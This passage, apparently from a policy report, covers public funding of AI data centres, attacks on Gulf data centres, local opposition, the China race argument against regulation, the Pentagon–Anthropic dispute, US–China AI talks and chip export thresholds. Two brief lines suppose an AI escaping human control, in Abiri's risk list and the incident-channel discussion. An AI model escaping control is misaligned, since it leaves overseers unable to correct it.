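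The role of governments is clearer in a newer OpenAI project in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing a 10-gigawatt campus there at a former uranium plant, one of the 16 federal sites that CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* mentions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) puts the cost at over $500 billion, as much as all of Stargate was expected to cost.

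| Who | What they contribute | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and runs the campus; pays for $4.2 billion of power lines | Private |
| OpenAI | Rents the campus for 20 years, paying as each part is ready | Private |
| NVIDIA | Buys $1.5 billion of SB Energy; would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of losses on a sale | Private |
| US Energy Department | Provides part of the land | Public |
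| Japan | Provides $33.3 billion for gas power plants | Largely state-backed |

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the figures for the power lines and the guarantee, and *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives the Japanese sum. Japan promised investments of this kind in its 2025 trade deal with Washington and relies on state-backed lenders to finance them. The largest identifiable public contribution to a flagship American AI project may therefore come from Japan, though this contribution remains uncertain until the plants are built. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and says the rest depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

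American taxpayers contribute mainly through state tax exemptions. Texas, which has three of the seven Stargate sites, exempts data centres from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. That figure covers the whole industry, and nobody has published Stargate's share.

European leaders announce private money in the same way. The European Commission launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion, and expected companies and investors to provide €150 billion of it.

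### What each framing buys

How a government would spend $10 billion on AI depends on its strategy. If it sees AI as a race for the frontier, it will want compute, but the money would cover only a fiftieth of the Ohio campus's reported cost. Such a government therefore usually offers land and permits and lets companies pay for construction. If it cares more about diffusion, it could give a million workers $10,000 of training each. If it wants sovereignty, it could pay for almost two grants like the one in Dresden.

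The Dresden plant also shows how money budgeted for technological sovereignty can miss its target. The plant is designed to make older types of chip, mostly for cars and industrial machines. These are useful to Europe, whose carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, but they aren't suited to training frontier AI models.

China spends public money both to spread the use of AI and to rely less on foreign technology. Shanghai's vouchers help small companies rent compute, which fits the national AI+ policy. Local subsidies halve power bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more electricity than NVIDIA's for the same work. Part of that money therefore offsets the extra electricity cost of favouring domestic chips.

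The European Union's AI spending doesn't closely match the Commission's concern about slow adoption. The Commission set aside about €1 billion for its Apply AI Strategy, compared with a planned €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Computers cost more than advice, so a gap is natural, but a ratio of 20 to 1 looks more like an attempt to compete in AI development than a plan to help businesses and hospitals use AI.

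Public money for compute can also produce work that nobody uses. The Bennett School cites a Cambridge report that found that Britain funds computing and research without getting public bodies to commit to using the results. If a hospital, for example, agreed to buy a diagnostic tool that proved successful, the developer would have a first customer and the state would learn whether the tool works.

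### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a data centre in Bahrain, and customers in the region lost services. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and NVIDIA among the companies whose Gulf operations it considered military targets. It then threatened, as Clancy and Naugle recount, to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion site in Abu Dhabi, but didn't carry out the threat.

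Cloud companies keep copies of data in several buildings so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the service. This protects against independent accidents, but an enemy can attack several buildings on the same day. Spreading compute over more distant sites would help, but would lose some of the savings that make a giant campus attractive. It would be hardest for training, which works best when thousands of chips are close together.

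Air defence is another way to protect data centres, and it is a public cost that no investment announcement includes. A company can buy insurance and thicker roofs, but only the state can shoot down missiles. A government that calls a private data centre strategic and lets its armed forces use it gives an enemy more reason to attack the site and takes on more of the duty to protect it. The Gulf states had offered investors cheap energy and quick permits, but these advantages count for less if the site also needs air defence.

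The damage to three buildings provides little evidence about how a larger attack would go, but it does show that an adversary will treat commercial data centres as targets. Planners in Taiwan, South Korea or Poland can't ignore that risk, though planners in Ohio probably can for now.

### American opposition to data centres

In the United States, the more immediate obstacle is voters. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracked support for building data centres across the country:

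| Survey | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 36% | 53% |

Dislike of AI doesn't fully explain the change. Support was only two points higher when Change Research didn't mention AI in the question. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to a nearby data centre rose from 49 to 61 percent between spring and summer, while opinions of AI stayed the same. Frequent users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it. Most Republicans also opposed local data centres, despite the president's support for building them.

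Few opponents have lived beside a data centre. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8 percent said they knew of one near their home. Their concerns include electricity, water, noise and land, and some of these are easier to fix than others. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will recirculate their cooling water, but at least three will burn gas on site because the grid can't supply them soon enough. The Chinese accounts that posted about electricity bills had almost no audience, so they can't explain a change of this size.

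The opposition has begun to affect projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The total overstates the permanent loss, because a delayed project may still go ahead. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a Stargate site is under construction, voted about two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Lordstown, Ohio, another Stargate host, has banned new ones.

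States followed in July, when New York paused incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). In August the Republican governor of Texas stopped new grid approvals until officials had audited the queue. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts that queue at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. That is about five times the Texas grid's record peak, so many of the requests must be speculative. An audit could help serious developers by removing the speculative requests.

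On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Texas, James Talarico won his Senate race after calling for an end to the sales tax exemption. Local votes can't cancel a federal land deal, and the Pike County project continues. The local results are also a weaker guide to national opinion than the surveys, because the places that voted chose to hold the vote.

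The strategic argument has not persuaded much of the public. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 38 percentage points. Some may have meant that AI would intensify the rivalry, not that it would weaken the US position, but either view is awkward for a government that presents data centres as the way to win.

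### Falling shares and private guarantees

AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the midterms, and the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost 5.5 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

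Share prices matter for projects that depend on new capital, even though they are a poor measure of whether AI is useful. OpenAI plans to pay its Ohio rent from revenue and money raised from investors. NVIDIA's guarantee is meant to protect SB Energy if OpenAI can't pay. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and NVIDIA's own income would then be falling too, making the guarantee less reliable just when SB Energy needed it.

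If private backers ran out of money halfway through a project, Washington would have to choose between rescuing it and abandoning something it had called vital to national security. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. Lenders may still expect one, which would encourage them to take more risk.

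### What public money has returned

No one has yet measured the return on the recent AI programmes, most of which are too new. Older evidence gives some reason for optimism about research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to estimate the causal effect of government-funded research in rich countries. They found that a 10 percent increase in public funding led companies in the same industry to raise their own research spending by about 5 percent. Strategic motives can therefore produce useful research, but the finding does not extend to spending on data centres.

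Tax breaks have a worse record. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of American business incentives and concluded in 2018 that the incentives changed between 2 and 25 percent of the decisions they were meant to influence. Even if the upper figure applied to Texas, about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion would go to data centres that would have come anyway. Incentives might sway data centres more often, since they can locate in many places, but moving one from Ohio to Texas adds nothing to American power.

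The Ohio campus would be a very expensive way to create jobs. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, which comes to about $200 million of investment per permanent job. Because most of the money is private, the high cost is mainly a reason for officials not to justify a subsidy by the number of jobs it will create.

Chinese local governments have built data centres that too few customers wanted. Reuters reported in 2025 that many ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and Beijing began planning a network to sell the surplus. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that China's industrial policies across all sectors cost about 4 percent of GDP a year and lowered productivity by about 1 percent. Beijing may accept this expense and lost productivity to get chips that other countries can't withhold, but then it should judge the spending by how many such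 chips it gets.

The government's stake in Intel is a rare case where anyone can look up the return on a public investment. By January 2026 the stake was worth more than twice what the government had paid. Part of that gain probably came from the government's involvement, which made investors more confident that Intel would survive. The investment was meant to provide a secure American source of advanced chips, and a higher share price is only indirect evidence of progress toward that aim.

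Goals such as "leadership" are even harder to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about artificial general intelligence are set so far in an undefined future that investors can never find them broken. The essay is a theoretical argument built on selected statements, and it underrates how many promises about AI have since come true. But its criticism also applies to public budgets. A ministry can miss a target of 10,000 trained technicians by 2028, but if it promises to stay ahead of China, it can ask for more money whether it is ahead or behind.

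## Regulation under strategic competition

A government that believes it is in an AI race can spend money to go faster or remove rules that might slow its companies down. Removing rules requires no public spending, and in Washington the race with China has become a standard argument against regulating AI. But fear of rivals and attackers has also led governments to test AI models and to tell developers what the state may do with those models.

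### The argument and its three premises

People who argue that regulation would cost a country the race rely on three premises. Rules slow the country's AI developers, its rivals don't slow down as well, and the lead it loses harms its security. A simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

*Security cost of a rule = (delay at home − delay in the rival country) × security value of a month's lead*

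If a safety rule delays American companies by three months while China's own rules delay Chinese companies by two, the United States loses one month of its lead. The rule is worth having if it prevents more harm than that extra month of lead would have prevented.

All three quantities depend on the rule. A duty to label AI-generated images might delay a frontier developer by a few days, while a licensing system might delay it by a year. The race argument can therefore be right about one rule and wrong about another, but politicians usually apply it to regulation in general.

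### The campaign against state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so American states have written their own, on subjects from faked videos and hiring software to the safety plans of frontier developers. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state rules could weaken national security. Google asked for pre-emption, a federal law that would override state rules affecting frontier models.

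In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed it, and much of the debate was about children, artists and consumers, whose concerns the race argument barely addresses.

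Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed to get pre-emption into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order states that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws may lose some federal broadband funding. The order also calls for a federal law to override the states, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

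A president can order lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but can't repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards pre-empting state AI laws since December 2025. It was still doing so at the end of November 2026.

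In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend states' power over AI development for three years and, in exchange, require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the bill and reports that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could bring a federal standard, though they expect the patchwork of state laws to survive.

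Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different sets of state rules. But that complaint would be just as valid if China had no AI industry, and a single national law would resolve it whether the law was strict or lax. The argument about racing China is needed only to justify banning state laws without replacing them. Even then, it applies to few of those laws, because a law against fake pornography or biased hiring software doesn't slow the training of a frontier model.

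### Abiri's reply and AI Now's suspicion

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, defines the "Regulation Sacrifice" as the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Few people make so strong a claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for example, asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Refuting the extreme view therefore doesn't settle whether a particular rule is worth the delay it causes.

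Abiri first disputes that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted almost twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. He argues that if a lead disappears within months, a country that drops its safeguards accepts lasting risks for a temporary benefit.

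Some of his other figures exaggerate how fast the gap closed. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. But by then the best models were answering most of the questions correctly, which left little room for their scores to differ. All these figures are also nearly two years old. They support the claim that rivals catch up quickly, but don't rule out a longer lead if AI begins to speed up its own development.

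Abiri also argues that racing without rules makes a country less safe even if it wins. In the near term he expects more disinformation and hacking, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls. Hacking skills, for example, reached everyone through open-weight models soon after the leader developed them. But a domestic rule would not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing GLM-5.3. Domestic regulation mainly delays dangers of this kind unless other countries adopt it too.

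The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, focuses on who benefits from the race argument. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) says companies once invoked China mainly to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, for example, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now argues that companies now also cite the race to seek government support, such as land, power and contracts.

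The companies' interest doesn't make the argument false, and AI Now has its own long-standing aim of limiting the industry's power.

### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it published some of the most detailed estimates of compliance costs. For a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, it expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checks. Together, these come to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality-management system might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

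The second figure could ruin a company with a single small product, but is trivial for one that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Such paperwork therefore slows the spread of AI through ordinary businesses more than it slows frontier development. If Ding is right that diffusion decides which country gains most, that is a serious drawback, though not the one politicians usually warn about. The Commission seems to have accepted part of this criticism. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

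Abiri replies that good rules can speed companies up, and takes most of his evidence from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision. Those firms raised 15 percent more money and reached the market faster. But the regulator chose them, and the scheme works partly by relaxing the usual process, so it is better evidence for flexible rules than for more rules.
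- The median time the US drug regulator takes to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992. The first of these made companies pay fees, which let the regulator hire more reviewers. AI agencies could copy this.
- In a survey, 57 percent of institutional investors said that clear rules would do most to help their market grow. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

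He concedes that bad rules exist. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

Delays matter more than fees to a frontier developer. If better software doubles effective compute every six months, the pace in Sytsma's study, a 30-day halt would put a company's rivals about 12 percent ahead in effective compute, and a 90-day halt would put them about 41 percent ahead. If the doubling time were one month, rivals would have two times as much effective compute after the shorter halt and eight times as much after the longer one.

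These figures are based on the assumption that all work stops while officials examine a model. In practice, the company can train its next model during the review, and its own researchers can use the one being examined. A review before release mainly delays sales, along with the revenue and experience that come from wide use. It would slow development much less.

### Whether China slows down

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, so its companies are not racing ahead unregulated. Those that offer generative AI services to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, for about six months.

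The delays soon shortened. By early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, 11 companies had reportedly received approval, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. The regulators had also softened the rules before adopting them. An early draft required every service to have a licence and all output to be true, which no language model can guarantee.

Abiri cites China's AI rules as evidence both that China regulates AI and that it loosens its rules to compete in the AI race. Both claims are partly true. Beijing kept its political controls but dropped requirements that would have slowed its companies without helping the Communist Party.

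China's AI rules apply to services for the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train and study a new model, or supply one to the armed forces, without having to comply with them. The rules also deal more with what a chatbot may say than with whether it could help someone make a weapon. They probably slow Chinese products more than Chinese frontier research, so the premise that rivals don't slow down is weakest for consumer chatbots and strongest for military AI. Nobody knows whether China would tighten its rules if the United States did, because no American government has tried it.

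### Using a lead to make room for rules

Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead leaves time for safety work also applies to regulation, since a country that is well ahead can accept rules that reduce its lead. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the United States could "spend" part of its lead on learning how its models work. Others would slow frontier development at home while restricting China's access to chips.

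On this view, measures against a rival and rules at home support each other. But the leading country can always claim that its lead isn't large enough yet, and companies and ministries that dislike a rule would have every reason to make that claim. No government has named the lead at which it would start to regulate. A law could set that threshold in advance, but officials would still have to measure the lead.

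Abiri's evidence is a problem for both this position and the one he attacks. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by dropping the rules, but it also has little time to spend.

### Testing models for security reasons

Presenting AI regulation as a security measure can also protect at least part of it. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its priorities and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Four months later the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Both countries kept testing models, but for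 a narrower range of risks.

Trump scrapped Biden's mandatory reporting rules on his first day back in office. According to NOTUS, his administration changed its tone on safety after Claude Mythos alarmed intelligence officials in the spring of 2026. The White House drafted an order requesting government access to developers' advanced models 90 days before release. Trump then cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 21 May, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

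Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It asks for 30 days instead of 90, a change that followed complaints from industry, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). It also gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

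Concern about attacks brought government testing back in this order, and concern about the country's lead in AI then cut the time for it by two-thirds. That cut is better evidence than most speeches that the race argument can change a decision, because the president gave the argument as his reason and the text changed within two weeks. Industry complaints pushed in the same direction, though, so the argument may not fully explain the change.

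AI companies can still choose whether to give officials access to their models. Careful companies that want government customers have good reason to take part, but officials most need to see the models of careless companies, which can refuse. In late September the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

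### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also impose terms on AI developers when it buys from them. Hegseth's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said permitted lawful uses while respecting similar limits.

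Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the designation and upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

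Anthropic had brought separate challenges, and the Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its September ruling did not overturn the August judgment there. But the September ruling was more useful to the Pentagon because it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said afterward that it was considering its options.

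The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments and the law decide what soldiers may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to withdraw a tool from a commander because it disapproves of an operation. Anthropic's position is also serious, because requiring uses to be "lawful" restricts little where no law yet covers them. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, for example. A developer may also know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes.

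Neither argument explains why it wasn't enough for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy from another supplier. The label also threatens Anthropic's business with other military contractors and shows other developers what might happen to them if they set safety limits. It is hard to reconcile with the war in Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement and in which American forces used Claude within Maven. Replacing software takes time, but armed forces don't usually rely on a supplier they consider dangerous to help them choose targets.

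### Why the EU AI Act leaves out the military

The AI Act, which European lawmakers adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company.

The first reason is that the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union has little power to regulate it. For defence, according to the Act's preamble, international law is also a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force and other military activities. The second reason is that governments, notably France's, wanted a broad exemption and would probably not have accepted the Act without one.

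Whether the Act covers a system depends on how it is used, not on who made it. Software used only to identify tanks for an army is exempt, but the Act applies if the police later use the same software to watch a demonstration. A company that sells a general chatbot to hospitals and to a defence ministry must follow the rules for the civilian product, but the ministry's military use is exempt.

Campaigners fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover border checks or the surveillance of protesters. A 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court offers some protection. In a case about phone and internet records, the court held that a state can't escape EU law merely by saying a measure serves national security.

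Because of the exemption, the Act can't directly slow European military AI, whatever it costs civilian companies. It can do so indirectly, if complying with it leaves a small company that serves both markets with less to spend on military work. But the exemption also leaves systems like Gospel and Maven, which can do the most immediate harm, outside the most comprehensive AI law in any democracy.

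### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If fear of a rival discourages regulation at home, an agreement with that rival should make regulation easier. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

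The visit produced commitments to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and the two versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but China's English text calls it AI throughout. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China added in a separate account of the leaders' talks that AI should stay under human control.

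Neither side has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each country would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned almost at once that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

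Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a television interview on 20 November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Both reports of the agreement rest on Bessent's own remarks.

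| Commitment | Date | In writing? | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September 2026 | Yes, in each government's own text | What it can decide |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Yes, in each government's own text | What counts as an incident |
| AI "always under human control" | September 2026 | Only in China's account | What control requires |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | No, only Trump's remarks | What they are |
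| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | None reported, only Bessent's remarks | What "involved" and "major" mean |

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. As Bessent described it, the understanding might require no change. A person approves each strike that Maven recommends, so the United States could say it already complies. A small drone that picks its own target might also be allowed, because one drone attack is unlikely to count as a major military action. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a person had reviewed a target for an hour or just clicked a button.

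In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It wasn't binding either, but it was specific about the weapon and the decision, and both governments included it in their accounts.

The incident channel could be more useful than the broader promises, even though its terms are undefined. A government that detects a strange cyberattack, or suspects that a rival's AI has escaped its control, needs a quick way to ask what is happening before it retaliates. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before such a crisis. The record of their existing military hotlines supports this. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing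 declined.

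## Export controls on chips and computing power

Export controls can slow a rival country's AI companies, whereas domestic regulation mostly affects a country's own. An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has used such controls since October 2022 to limit China's computing power, but it has changed its policy several times on which chips to restrict and why. In November 2026 Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as chief executive of NVIDIA because of a scandal connected with enforcement of the controls.

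### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They cover goods shipped from America and also chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories use American software and equipment.

An exporter first compares the chip with a technical threshold. If the chip is above it, the exporter looks up the destination. The strictest rules apply to more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. The exporter must also check the buyer against the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that exporters may need a licence to supply, even with ordinary goods.

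Officials then decide on the licence application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter justifies an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they start without that presumption. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the export controls. A processor fits in a suitcase, and BIS can't see where it goes after the first buyer. The agency relies on site visits, tips and exporters' checks on their customers. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single BIS officer covered the whole of Southeast Asia.

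### Measuring a chip

The technical threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length*

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in multiplying grids of numbers. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a chip's score is about the same at either length.

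NVIDIA's H100, which companies used to train many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, does about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, does 74 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368.

Since October 2023, the most restricted class of data-centre chips has covered those with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test stops companies from splitting one restricted chip into several small ones. A second class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The newest controls, on remote access, apply to the same classes of chip (law firm Morrison Foerster,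 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Density | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Just below both classes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Most restricted class |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 4,800 | Most restricted class |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 22 | 8,000 | Most restricted class |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2,400 line, which it does by 32 points. But TPP leaves out memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. To generate each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 can therefore answer a single user about a fifth faster, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's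 TPP. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once or trains a model, because arithmetic then becomes the limit.

### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration imposed the first controls in October 2022, citing the danger that China would use advanced chips for weapons and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Previously, the aim had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

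The 2022 threshold covered only chips that reached both a performance of 4,800 and a set speed for the links between chips. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the H800, which had slower links but calculated as fast as the H100. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the base of the model that surprised American officials in January 2025. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and added the density test, and NVIDIA responded with the H20.

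In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, China remained barred, and most other countries each got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, saying it would hold back American innovation and treat friendly countries as second-class.

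Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed faster. In April 2025 his administration told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed this decision, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he also linked the reversal to the trade deal on rare earths.

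In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. A January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits. The rule's conditions include independent testing and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

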